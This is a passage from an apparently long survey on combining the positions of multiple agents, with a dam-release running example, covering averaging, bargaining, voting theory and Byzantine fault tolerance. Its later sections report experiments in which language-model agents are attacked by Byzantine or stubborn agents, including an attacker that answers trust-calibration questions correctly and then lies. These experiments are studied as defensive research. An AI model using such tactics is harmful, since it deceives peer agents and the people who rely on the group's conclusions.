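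In the dam example, suppose E has a curvature of 4 and the other four agents have a curvature of 1. Each agent gives everyone a weight of one-fifth, and *α* is 0.01. Each agent starts at its client's favourite release, where its slope is zero, so in the first round all five move to the average, 40. Ordinary averaging would stop there, but in the second round the slopes pull A back to 39.6, B and C to 39.8 and E up to 43.2, while D stays at 40. The average is now 40.48. It keeps rising until E's pull balances the others', when the agents are spread between about 53.6 and 56.2 and their average is about 54.3.

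The average stops slightly short of 55 because the step size is fixed. Nedić and colleagues show that part of the remaining error shrinks as the rounds go on and part depends on *α*. Smaller steps give a more accurate answer but take longer. If the steps shrink over time at a suitable rate, such as 1/*k*, the agents can converge to the exact optimum.

According to *Distributed Subgradient-based Multi-agent Optimization with More General Step Sizes* (2016), if only the rows of the trust-weight matrix sum to 1, the agents minimise a weighted sum of their losses. As with plain averaging, the columns must also sum to 1 for every agent to count equally. The method also needs each agent to use its client's true loss, because an agent that exaggerates the slope of that loss can shift the outcome in its favour.

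In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) apply distributed optimisation to value systems. They give each person a quadratic loss that is steeper for the values that person cares about most. In their example, four friends rate how well a private car serves safety as 7, 3, 3 and 1 out of 7. The second friend cares most about safety. If the four had to share one rating, their total loss would be smallest at about 3.06, below the plain mean of 3.5.

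However, they let agents respond only to others within a set distance, as in the bounded-confidence model, so the population can split into groups with separate agreements. The researchers tested this on 876 participants in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. With the widest limit, everyone ended up in one group. A limit equal to the median distance between participants produced eight groups, and the option of becoming the Netherlands' sustainable energy provider came first in one and last in another.

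Participants generally did better with narrower limits, which is unsurprising because they compromised only with people who already resembled them. The narrowest limit produced 45 groups, many with a single member. Separate agreements are useful if a municipality can adopt different policies in different areas, but not for the dam, which has only one release.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the scale of utility

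The best-known argument for adding up losses comes from the economist John Harsanyi. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) cites his 1955 paper for the result that a positive weighted sum is the only way to combine utilities that meets certain conditions of rationality. These conditions include the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which require choices between gambles to be consistent. Anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Roughly, if the clients and the group all choose in this way and agree on the probabilities, and if the group respects any preference that all the clients share, then the group must be maximising a weighted sum of the clients' utilities.

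Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a geometric argument for a closely related result about policies, which are plans for what to do in each situation. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one client without being worse for another. Every such policy maximises some weighted sum of the clients' expected utilities. To show this, they plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are those utilities. The group can choose between two policies by tossing a coin with any bias, so every point on the line between them is also available, and the region of available points is convex. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the region's outer edge, where one can draw a straight line that leaves the whole region on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights.

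The theorem does not determine what the weights should be. Every fixed release from 20 to 80 is Pareto-optimal for the dam, because any change within that range hurts A's client or E's. A policy that serves one client and ignores everyone else can be Pareto-optimal too.

The theorem rules out some attractive alternatives, such as maximising the utility of whoever is worst off, because this moves all the weight to a different client whenever the worst-off client changes. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* describes a family of rules that runs from the average utility to the lowest utility. Someone who prefers the egalitarian end has to reject one of Harsanyi's conditions, most plausibly the requirement that the group choose between gambles as an individual would.

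Utilities also have no common scale. If *u* describes a client's choices between gambles, 4*u* describes them equally well, yet multiplying the utility of E's client by 4 moves the best release from 40 to 55. Observing the clients' choices cannot settle whether their losses have equal curvature, so the case for the plain mean depends on a judgement about how to compare one client's loss with another's.

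A common remedy is to rescale every client's utility to run from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best. With squared losses and a dam that can release between 0 and 100, the total rescaled utility is highest at a release of about 39. If the dam could release up to 200, that figure would rise to about 47, even though nobody wants a release above 80. The extra range makes the worst outcome much worse for the clients who want little water, so rescaling shrinks all their other losses.

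### The Nash product

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to settle a bargain without comparing scales. Let *d*ᵢ be the utility that client *i* gets if there is no agreement. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂) … (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ),

as long as every client gains from agreeing. Multiplying one client's utility by 4 multiplies the whole product by 4 for every outcome, so the best outcome stays the same.

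Suppose all five clients have squared losses and the gates stay shut if they fail to agree. The Nash product is then highest at a release of about 28.4. It is zero at the mean of 40, because A's client wants 20 and is no better off with 40 than with no release. The sum of the losses doesn't account for this, whereas the Nash product favours releases that give every client a reason to agree.

But the answer now depends on what happens without an agreement. If 10 flows through the dam by default, the solution falls to about 25.3. If the default is 60, there is nothing to bargain over, because E's client would refuse any lower release and the other four would refuse any higher one. Maximising the product therefore favours clients who benefit from the default. This is reasonable for a contract that anyone may refuse, but much less so if the default is unfair.

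*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) reports an experiment in which people and the language model GPT-4 chose the best compromise. When the same option had both the highest sum and the highest product, people usually chose it. GPT-4 did so less often, which suggests that it used some other standard. A client should therefore not assume that a language-model agent told to "find a fair compromise" will maximise either the sum or the product.

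### Clients who expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch (2017) showed in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that when the clients disagree on them, fixed weights can leave all the clients worse off by their own expectations.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot will see a red cake and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see a green one. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. The robot cannot achieve this result with any fixed weights. With roughly equal weights it always splits the cake, and with weights that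 strongly favour one person it always gives that person everything.

The general rule multiplies each client's starting weight by the probability the client gave to what the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing a red cake changes the ratio of their weights to 0.9 to 0.1, or nine to one. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must follow this rule. The agent uses each client's own beliefs to judge what is good for that client, and shifts priority towards the clients whose predictions come true. If the clients have the same beliefs, their relative weights stay the same and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

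Critch describes this as settling a bet. The calculation looks like ordinary learning from evidence, where a good forecaster earns more trust, but here it also gets more of what it wants.

The result is less attractive when judged by the true odds. If the true chance of red is one half, each gets 15 on average from the bet and 20 from sharing. Whatever the true chance is, their utilities add up to 30 with the bet and 40 without it. The bet appeals to both only because at least one of them is mistaken about the colour, so it is unclear whether a better-informed agent should go along with it.

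The theorem also assumes that the clients know one another's beliefs and still disagree. Critch points out that this is unrealistic when one client has seen something the others have not. If E has noticed a sign that the dam is in danger, the other clients should want to learn about it before agreeing to any bet. He lists honest reporting and the clients' alternatives to an agreement as further unsolved problems. Critch and Russell add that clients must remain willing to honour the agreement after they lose the bet.

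### Left or right of the obstacle

Two agents steer one vehicle towards an obstacle. One proposes going left (−1) and the other proposes going right (+1). Each slightly prefers its own side but would much rather go the other way than crash. The mean of their proposals is 0, which steers the vehicle straight into the obstacle.

The mean fails here because the loss is not convex. With a convex loss, a client never does worse at the mean than it would on average if the group picked one of the proposals at random. The steering loss has a low point on each side and a peak between them, so this guarantee does not hold.

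Distributed optimisation may not help either. For simplicity, suppose the agents have no slight preferences and both have the loss (*x*² − 1)², which is 0 at −1 and +1 and rises to 1 at 0. The slope is zero at their starting positions, −1 and +1, so equal averaging takes both agents to 0. They stay there because the slope is also zero, even though 0 is the worst point between their two proposals. Both agents have the same goal in this example, so conflicting goals cannot be the cause.

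Abia and colleagues describe a similar problem with moral values. Two people may both rank security first, but one may take it to mean widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. The aggregate will still rank security first, but with a meaning that may match nobody's view. Abia and colleagues suggest leaving a value out of the aggregate if people interpret it too differently, or replacing it with separate values such as public and private security.

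One reply is to average the agents' policies instead of their actions. If one policy is certain to go left and the other certain to go right, their average is a fair coin toss between left and right, and it never goes straight. Critch specifies that the agent makes such a choice once and then keeps to it. If it tossed a new coin every moment, the vehicle could zigzag into the obstacle.

Randomising leads to a larger expected loss when a compromise would have worked, though. If the dam's operators picked one of the five proposals at random, the expected total squared loss would be 4,400, twice the loss at the mean. Taking turns loses about as much on each occasion, but when the same choice keeps coming up, it stops the results from depending on luck. For example, the vehicle can pass this obstacle on the left and the next one on the right. This doesn't help a client who cares only about the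 present obstacle.

Another reply is to keep the centroid but choose the nearest option that is actually available. Koundouri, Papayiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty*, give a general version of this for cases in which an ordinary average may not be a possible position at all. Compass headings are a simple example, since the arithmetic mean of 350° and 10° is 180°, the opposite direction. Their solution, the Fréchet barycentre, is the available option *z* that minimises

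Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*d*(*z*, *x*ᵢ)²,

where *d* is a measure of distance suited to the problem. For the two headings, with distance measured around the circle, it is 0°. When *d* is ordinary distance, the formula for *S*(*x*) shows that this option is always the available one closest to the centroid.

Suppose the vehicle would hit the obstacle anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. The nearest available options are then −0.5 and 0.5, which tie, so the group still needs a way to choose between them. Both also pass as close to the obstacle as possible, closer than either agent proposed. The rule would work better if the options included only routes that the agents consider safe.

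Agents can also form opinions about the options instead of averaging the options' locations. *Tunable Spatial Task Allocation with Application to Maritime Swarms* (Thota, Paine and Bizyaeva, 2026) applies this approach to underwater vehicles that choose between survey sites. Each vehicle scores every site and adjusts its scores in response to the other vehicles' scores and its distance from the sites. The model amplifies differences between the scores until one site dominates, so the vehicle does not get stuck between several. In simulations, strong cooperation brought all the vehicles to one site, while strong antagonism spread them out as widely as possible.

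Amplification could break the tie at the obstacle by turning a slight lean to the left into a decision to go left. The choice may then depend on a small initial difference or on which site happened to be closer. That is acceptable if the agents mainly need to avoid a crash. But if one client had much more to lose from going left, the group would need to know that before the lean began to grow.

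## What happens when agents exaggerate, lie or malfunction?

The calculations so far assume that every agent reports its position truthfully. But if the dam releases the mean of the proposals, E has a reason to exaggerate. Proposing 100 instead of 80 raises the release from 40 to 44, which is closer to what E's client wants. The median stays at 30 however much E exaggerates.

In a group of *n* agents, a report that is *d* units too high raises the mean by *d*/*n*. If the average is weighted, the rise is *d* times the agent's influence weight. Without a cap on reports, a single agent can move the mean anywhere. For example, E could get a release of exactly 80 by proposing 280. An agent with a broken sensor can unintentionally shift the mean just as far.

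### Median rules

A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can get a better outcome by misreporting, whatever the others report. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules are strategy-proof when the options lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if an agent has one ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it in either direction. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) restates and extends his result.

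The median is one such rule. A's client wants 20, and the median is 30. A can propose any number up to 30 without changing the median, and a higher proposal would only move it further from 20. The same holds for any agent, because an agent can move the median only by proposing a number on the other side of it, which pushes the median further from the agent's ideal point.

Moulin found that the other anonymous rules of this kind are also medians, but with fixed extra ballots, called phantoms, added to the agents' own. Five agents need at most four phantoms. If all four are at 100, the median of the nine ballots is the highest proposal, 80, and if all four are at 0, it is the lowest, 20. Both rules are strategy-proof, so a strategy-proof rule isn't necessarily fair. Whoever places the phantoms has great power over the outcome, and has to place them before the agents report.

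If the phantoms are spaced evenly, at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the dam releases 40. Jennings and colleagues show that this version is the best strategy-proof rule on average if losses grow with the square of distance and ideal points are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. It is also the only proportional strategy-proof rule, so if one client in five wants 100 and the others want 0, the release is 20.

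These results depend on single-peaked preferences. Suppose A's client runs a turbine that works best at a release of 20 and nearly as well at 40, but vibrates dangerously at 30. If A honestly proposes 20, the median is 30. If A proposes 40, the median becomes 40, so A gains by lying. When preferences can take any form and at least three outcomes are possible, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that dictatorship is the only strategy-proof rule.

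Strategy-proofness also concerns only what agents want, given what they already believe. It removes E's motive to exaggerate its ideal release, but if E has seen a crack in the dam and honestly reports 80, the median is still 30.

### When everyone manipulates the average

If E can exaggerate, the other agents can too. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, analyse voting when every voter knows what the others want and reports strategically. A voter who thinks the average will be too high reports the lowest number allowed, and one who thinks it will be too low reports the highest. Only a voter who can bring the average exactly to its ideal point might report something in between.

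If reports at the dam must be between 0 and 100, then in equilibrium A, B and C report 0 while D and E report 100, and the mean is 40. D's client gets what it wants, and no other agent can get a better result for its client by changing its report. Renault and Trannoy prove that such a game always has exactly one equilibrium outcome. Here that outcome happens to equal the honest mean. If E's client wanted 100, the honest mean would be 44, but the equilibrium would still be 40.

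With equal weights and no tighter cap on reports, the formula for the equilibrium gives the median of the clients' ideal points and the four evenly spaced phantoms. A group that expects everyone to manipulate the average could therefore use the phantom median from the start and get the same release. The agents would then have no reason to lie, and the record would contain what each client wanted instead of zeros and hundreds.

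The outcome also depends on the range of reports allowed. If agents could report up to 400 but not below 0, E would report 400, the other four would report 0, and the dam would release 80. With no limits in either direction there would be no equilibrium, since E could always raise its report and A could always lower its own in response.

Renault and Trannoy nevertheless think that averaging can protect minorities better than majority voting, which selects the median when the options lie on a line. They give the example of a town dividing public money between Arabic and Hebrew schools. If everyone cares about only one kind of school, majority voting gives all the money to the larger group's schools, although both groups pay taxes. Under average voting, each group's schools receive a share equal to that group's weight. Some tax systems already work like this. In Ontario, for instance, households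 could choose whether their property taxes went to public or separate school boards.

They count a minority as protected if switching from the median to the average moves the outcome towards the minority's own median ideal point without overshooting it. Protection is guaranteed if the minority's share of the total weight lies between the majority outcome and that ideal point, all measured on a scale from 0 to 1. E's share is 0.2, below the majority outcome of 0.3, so the guarantee does not apply. E's client still gains from the switch, because D also wants more than 30 and reports 100.

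Strategic averaging can also hurt a small minority. Suppose the five clients want 55, 60, 70, 75 and 90. The median is 70, but strategic averaging produces 60, which is worse for the client who wants 90. With equal weights and the full range of reports available, strategic averaging never gives a more extreme result than the median. This helps a minority if the majority outcome is near one end of the scale and the minority wants something closer to the middle or past it, but it hurts a minority that wants something even more extreme than the majority.

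Renault and Trannoy suggest setting a minimum permitted report where the minority is too small, and a maximum where it would gain too much. They acknowledge that a cap can rule out an outcome even if everybody wants it.

### Agreement despite faulty agents

The voters in these models lie to get something they want, so a designer can predict what they will report. A Byzantine agent may do anything, including sending different numbers to different agents. A classic theorem from 1980, which Anand and Pappas take as their starting point, states that *N* agents that can all communicate directly can guarantee exact agreement despite *B* Byzantine agents if and only if

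*N* ≥ 3*B* + 1.

Five agents can therefore tolerate one Byzantine agent, and tolerating two takes seven. The bound is higher than the 2*B* + 1 agents needed for an honest majority because a Byzantine agent can tell two agents different things. Anand and Pappas explain the bound as giving the honest agents a majority, which does not account for the extra agents. With only three agents, suppose agent B tells A that E proposed 80, while E tells A that it proposed 20. A knows one of them is lying but cannot tell which. Exact agreement also takes at least *B* + 1 rounds of messages. In a network where some agents cannot communicate directly, *B* must also be less than half the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network.

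Approximate agreement requires only that the honest agents finish within some small distance of one another. A trimming filter makes this possible. In each round, every honest agent

1. collects the values from all the agents and sorts them,
2. discards the *B* lowest and the *B* highest, and
3. calculates its next position from the rest, for example by averaging them.

Suppose five agents estimate the water level behind the dam. Four honest agents report 50, 51, 52 and 53 metres, and the fifth has a broken sensor that reports 900. The plain mean is 221.2 metres. With *B* = 1, the filter discards 50 and 900, and the average of the rest is 52.

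If the fifth agent sends 900 to some agents and 0 to others, those that receive 0 discard 0 and 53 and move to 51. The honest agents were up to 3 metres apart and are now at most 1 metre apart. Further rounds can bring them closer.

The filter works because an extreme false value can survive only if the filter has discarded an honest value at least as extreme. The remaining values therefore all fall within the range of the honest agents' values. A liar can still shift the result, but only within that range.

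In a sparser network, each agent trims only the values it receives from its neighbours. The network needs enough links between its parts, because a group whose members each hear from only one or two outsiders might discard everything those outsiders report. The exact condition is that, after any *B* agents are removed, for any two separate groups of the remaining agents, at least one group contains an agent that hears from *B* + 1 or more of the remaining agents outside its group.

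### Trimming with language-model agents

The theorem establishes that a suitable algorithm exists, but agents following a prompt may not behave like one. Berdoz and colleagues found that one Byzantine agent was enough to make consensus collapse in their game. Anand and Pappas tested whether the classical filter could prevent this.

The researchers used 15 honest agents, all running the small model Llama-3.2-3B, and added a growing number of Byzantine agents. The honest agents had to settle on one whole number between 0 and 50, and saw only the proposals from the previous round. The researchers told some Byzantine agents to push the numbers up and others to push them down, to split the honest agents. With 15 honest agents, the theorem allows for up to seven Byzantine ones.

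The honest agents often failed to agree well below that limit. In a set of ten trials at the standard temperature setting, which controls how random the model's output is, they agreed 70 per cent of the time with no Byzantine agents, 10 per cent with two and 30 per cent with four. With six Byzantine agents, the honest agents never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

Anand and Pappas then trimmed the proposals before the honest agents saw them. Consensus rose to nearly 100 per cent over 30 trials for each number of Byzantine agents, even when that number exceeded the theoretical limit. They do not take this as evidence against the theorem, which concerns the worst possible attack. Their Byzantine agents did not know about the filter and pushed towards the ends of the scale, where it removes values. A cleverer attacker could keep its proposals within the honest agents' range.

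The filter also needs a value for *B*, which a designer rarely knows. Anand and Pappas therefore set it to expect six Byzantine agents when there were none, two or four, and the honest agents agreed in all ten trials in each case. With no Byzantine agents, the filter discarded 12 honest proposals in every round. That is harmless in a game where the agents only have to agree on a number, but if each proposal had represented a client, most of the clients would have had no influence on the result.

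On a sparser network, the filter made little difference. Even without it, the honest agents agreed in most trials with up to four Byzantine agents, the most for which that network met the theoretical condition. Anand and Pappas name richer tasks, such as agreeing on a plan, as the next step. Trimming will be harder to apply to plans, which have no obvious lowest or highest value.

An honest agent that averages trimmed values stays within the honest range, but a language model may not average the opinions it receives. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models with up to 9 billion parameters changed their stated confidence in a claim after hearing from another agent. Some moved away from the other agent's position, or to a point outside the range of the opinions they had seen. In simulations based on these measurements, groups of four of the models gradually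 became confident that false claims were true. Trimming would not prevent this, because it removes outliers and here the whole group shifts together.

### Stubborn agents

An agent that refuses to change its position can draw the others to it, so an attacker does not need to report extreme numbers. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) studied this attack on language-model agents using the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which accounted for 85 to 98 per cent of the variation in the agents' changing beliefs, depending on the language model and task.

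If the honest agents are partly stubborn too, the attacker's share of the final average depends on its place in the network. Let *ψ* be the pull of other agents' views on an honest agent, from 0 to 1. For an attacker at the hub of a star-shaped network, through which all messages pass, the share is

1/*N* + *ψ*(*N* − 1)/*N*.

With six agents and *ψ* = 0.5, this is about 58 per cent. The attacker's share is about 31 per cent in a network where everyone is connected and gives equal weight to all the others, and about 23 per cent when the attacker is at the edge of a star.

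The experiments produced the same ranking. Abedini and colleagues had six agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with one agent instructed to defend a wrong answer. They used questions that the honest agents all got right when there was no attacker. Honest agents started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one 65 per cent of the time with the attacker at the hub, 33 per cent in a fully connected network and 24 per cent with the attacker at the edge. Many practical systems have a coordinating agent at the hub, so an attacker that takes control of it has the strongest position available.

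Making the honest agents more stubborn generally reduced the attacker's success, but it also makes legitimate agreement harder to reach. Abedini and colleagues therefore tried adjusting trust. Before the discussion, the agents answered ten test questions with known answers, and the system used their scores to tell each agent how much to trust the others. This worked until the attacker learned to answer the test questions correctly and lie afterwards. Rechecking the agents on a random fifth of the later questions restored much of the protection. The table gives the attacker's success rate for three of the models.

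| Model | No defence | Trust from test questions | Attacker cheats on the test | Random rechecks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |

Unlike trimming, this defence is based on agents' records rather than their distance from the group, so a reliable agent can keep its influence even when it disagrees with everyone else. But the system needs questions with known answers, so it can assess agents only on matters of fact, not on preferences such as the 80 that E's client wants.

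### What trimming costs

If the dam's operators discard the lowest and highest proposals, A's 20 and E's 80, the average of the remaining three is 33.3. Any proposal of 40 or more from E would give the same result.

The filter discards E's 80 whether E is lying, honestly reporting an unusual goal or warning of a danger to the dam, and A's client also loses its influence on the result. Preventing a single agent from raising the release with a false report also blocks true reports.

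Trimming also works only when few agents are faulty. When several make the same mistake, the correct agent becomes the outlier. This happened on 5 November 2014 to a Lufthansa Airbus A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich with 109 people on board. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau, describes what went wrong.

The aircraft had three sensors measuring its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift, so the flight computers push the nose down when the angle passes a certain limit. About eight minutes after take-off, one sensor froze and its reading stayed at 4.2°. A minute later, a second froze at 4.6°. The third sensor was not frozen, according to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, a summary of the investigation.

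The computers compared each reading with the mean of all three and rejected any that was too far away. This check works when one sensor fails. But if two sensors give the same wrong value, the correct reading is twice as far from the mean as the wrong ones. The median would have been no better, since the middle value would also have come from a frozen sensor.

The computers used only the first two sensors for their calculations as long as they accepted both, so at first they relied on the frozen readings without having to reject the third sensor. The limit falls as an aircraft flies faster, and near Pamplona it dropped below the frozen readings. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down. He pulled back on the stick, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. About a minute after the autopilot went off, the computers formally rejected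 the third sensor.

The captain levelled the aircraft at about 27,000 feet, after it had dropped some 4,000 feet, but had to keep pulling back on the stick. An onboard fault message pointed to the third sensor, and technicians on the ground first suggested switching off its data unit if necessary. The crew tried this, but it made no difference. The technicians then reviewed the readings and realised that the other two sensors might have frozen. When the crew switched off the second sensor's unit, the computers stopped forcing the nose down, and the aircraft landed safely.

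The two sensors had failed within about a minute of each other, in the same cold air, so their agreement was poor evidence that either was right. A month later, Airbus told crews that if this happened again, they should switch off two of the three data units, which disables the automatic protection. A later US Department of Transportation rule required operators to replace certain sensors on this family of aircraft.

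## How does averaging compare with voting and social choice theory?

Averaging suits readings from instruments that measure the same thing, but people who want different things more often vote. Theorists of social choice, the mathematical study of collective decisions, have examined voting methods since the eighteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines the field's basic object, the social choice rule, as a function that takes a profile, the list of every individual's ranking of the options, and returns one or more winners.

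Voting and averaging give almost the same result with two options but diverge with three or more. If each agent votes +1 for the first option and −1 for the second, the majority chooses the first when the mean vote is positive and the second when it is negative. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike and both options alike, and responds positively to changes of vote, so that one voter who switches sides can break a tie.

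### Arrow's theorem

Suppose one agent ranks three options *x*, *y*, *z*, a second ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*, and a third ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Two of the three prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*. Whatever the group picks, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. He looked for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking and meets five conditions:

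1. Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Ordering: the group ranking compares every pair of options and is transitive, so it never contains a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto principle: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, so does the group.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks *x* and *y* depends only on how the individuals rank *x* and *y*.
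5. Non-dictatorship: there is no individual whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Arrow's theorem states that if two or more people choose among more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

Averaging is not a counterexample to Arrow's theorem, because it fails two of the theorem's conditions. Suppose the dam's operators rank the possible releases by their total squared distance from the five proposals, so that the mean comes first. This ranking never contains a cycle, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. But the method works only if every client's preferences depend on distance from an ideal release, so it doesn't have a universal domain. It also breaks the independence condition. A, B and C prefer 30 to 40, while D and E prefer 40. The total squared distance is 2,700 at 30 and 2,200 at 40, so 40 ranks higher. If E's client wanted 50 instead of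 80, all five agents would still rank these two releases as before, but the totals would be 600 and 700, so 30 would rank higher.

Arrow excluded this extra information because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. His rules could therefore use only rankings. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains even if the rules also use how strongly each person prefers one option to another, measured on a scale private to that person. It disappears if gains and losses are comparable between people, because the group can then add them up. It also disappears if people's levels of welfare are comparable, because the group can then choose the option that is best for the person who is worst off.

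The mean depends on the first kind of comparison and the midrange on the second. Averaging therefore avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem by assuming a common scale, on which the same squared distance is equally bad for every client. Harsanyi's theorem does not provide that scale.

Even the Pareto principle is doubtful when people agree for incompatible reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chances. Alice and Bob's bet on the colour of the cake has the same structure.

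Arrow's theorem matters less when the agents share a goal and disagree about a fact. Its conditions are meant to treat people's preferences fairly, and one of them forbids letting a single member decide every outcome. But a group that wants to know the water level can reasonably rely on its one working sensor. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, treats language models' answers to a problem as their preferences and infers from the theorem that no optimal decision process exists, which does not follow if the problem has a right answer.

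### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A second impossibility result concerns honesty. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no social choice rule has all of the following properties:

1. It accepts every possible combination of rankings.
2. It always picks exactly one winner.
3. At least three options can win.
4. There is no dictator.
5. No voter can ever obtain an outcome it prefers by submitting a false ranking.

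Under the Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, a voter can gain by submitting a false ranking. With four options, each voter gives 4 points to their favourite and 3, 2 and 1 to the others in order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 15 voters give *z* 52 points and *x* 51, so *z* wins. One of them ranks the options *y*, *x*, *z*, *w*. If this voter instead submits *x*, *y*, *w*, *z*, then *x*, which the voter prefers to *z*, wins by 52 points to 51.

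The theorem doesn't cover the mean because the mean is not defined for every possible ranking, but agents can still gain by exaggerating when positions are averaged. Moulin's median rules avoid this problem by accepting only single-peaked preferences.

### Majority voting at the dam

Single-peaked preferences also prevent majority cycles. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have such preferences, the median voter's favourite beats every other option in a head-to-head vote. At the dam, a release of 30 beats any higher release by at least three votes to two, because A, B and C all prefer it, and beats any lower release by at least four votes to one.

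The mean of 40 therefore loses to 30 by three votes to two. The vote would be the same even if E's client stood to lose everything and the other four barely cared. The mean does depend on how far E is from the others, but distance is only a proxy for how strongly a client cares, and the mean would still be 40 if E's client had a steeper loss. To do better, the operators would have to ask the agents how much their clients care, which the agents could also exaggerate.

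Discussion can make voting work better without producing agreement. If it leads people to see the options along one common dimension, such as cost, their preferences may become single-peaked even though they still want different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this idea needs more study but is consistent with evidence from deliberative polls, which record people's preferences before and after a discussion.

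### Three depots and a charging station

In two dimensions, majority voting can fail even when every preference depends only on distance. Suppose agents F, G and H must choose a site for one charging station for delivery robots. Their clients' depots are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with 10 km sides, and each client wants the station as close to its own depot as possible.

The centroid is about 5.8 km from every depot. F and G both prefer the midpoint of the side between them, which is 5 km from each, so the centroid loses by two votes to one. It loses to the midpoints of the other two sides in the same way.

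A majority will also vote to move the station from any other site. No site is on all three of the straight lines through pairs of depots, so every site is off at least one of them. Moving the station straight towards that line brings it closer to both depots on the line, so two of the three agents will vote for the move.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. The table gives the distances in kilometres from each depot to the centroid and to three other sites, each a little off the midpoint of one side.

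| Site | From F | From G | From H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| P | 4.5 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| Q | 8.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| R | 5.5 | 8.7 | 4.5 |

P, Q and R each beat the centroid by two votes to one. But Q beats P, R beats Q, and P beats R. If the agents first vote between P and Q and then put the winner against R, they choose R. If they start with Q and R and then put the winner against P, they choose P. Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide where the station goes.

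Voting on each coordinate separately avoids the cycle, but the result then depends on the direction of the map's axes, while the centroid does not. If the horizontal axis runs along the side between F and G, the median of each coordinate gives the midpoint of that side, but turning the axis to run along the side between G and H moves the result to the midpoint of GH.

The centroid also always exists, and majorities that prefer another point gain little by moving there. Moving the station from the centroid to the midpoint between F and G brings it 0.8 km closer to each of them but 2.9 km further from H. If every kilometre matters equally to the clients, the centroid is better overall. Still, the agents will not stay there if any two of them can reopen the decision.

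### When no average exists

Averaging has difficulties of its own on some spaces. Suppose two agents steer one vehicle, and one proposes north while the other proposes south. If the operators treat the proposals as arrows of equal length and add them, the arrows cancel and leave no direction. Changing the second proposal from 179°, just east of south, to 181° nearly reverses the sum, from almost due east to almost due west.

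The economist Graciela Chichilnisky proved in 1980 that no rule for combining directions can meet all three of these apparently modest conditions at once. The rule must be continuous, so small changes in the proposals cause only small changes in the result. It must be anonymous, so it does not matter which agent makes which proposal. And it must respect unanimity, so if all the agents propose the same direction, the result is that direction.

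For two agents, the proof is short. If the second agent stays at north while the first turns once around the compass, the result changes continuously and ends where it began, so it makes some whole number of turns, *k*, which may be zero or negative. Because the rule is anonymous, the result also makes *k* turns if the second agent turns and the first stays at north. If both agents turn together, continuity implies that the result makes as many turns as it would if they turned one after the other, which is 2*k*. But the two agents agree all the way round, so unanimity requires the result to turn exactly once, which is impossible because no whole number satisfies 2*k* = 1.

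Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal found the general condition in 1983. On a connected and reasonably regular space, a rule with the three properties exists for groups of every size if and only if the space is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a single point within itself. Roughly, it must have no holes. Lines, planes and all other convex spaces are contractible, and on them the mean has all three properties. A circle is not contractible, and neither is the land surrounding a lake.

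In Chichilnisky's theorem, each point of the space is a preference. An agent's preference might be the direction in which it would most like to move the current outcome. If the outcome has two dimensions, these possible preferences form a circle, so the theorem applies even if the outcomes fill a plane with no holes.

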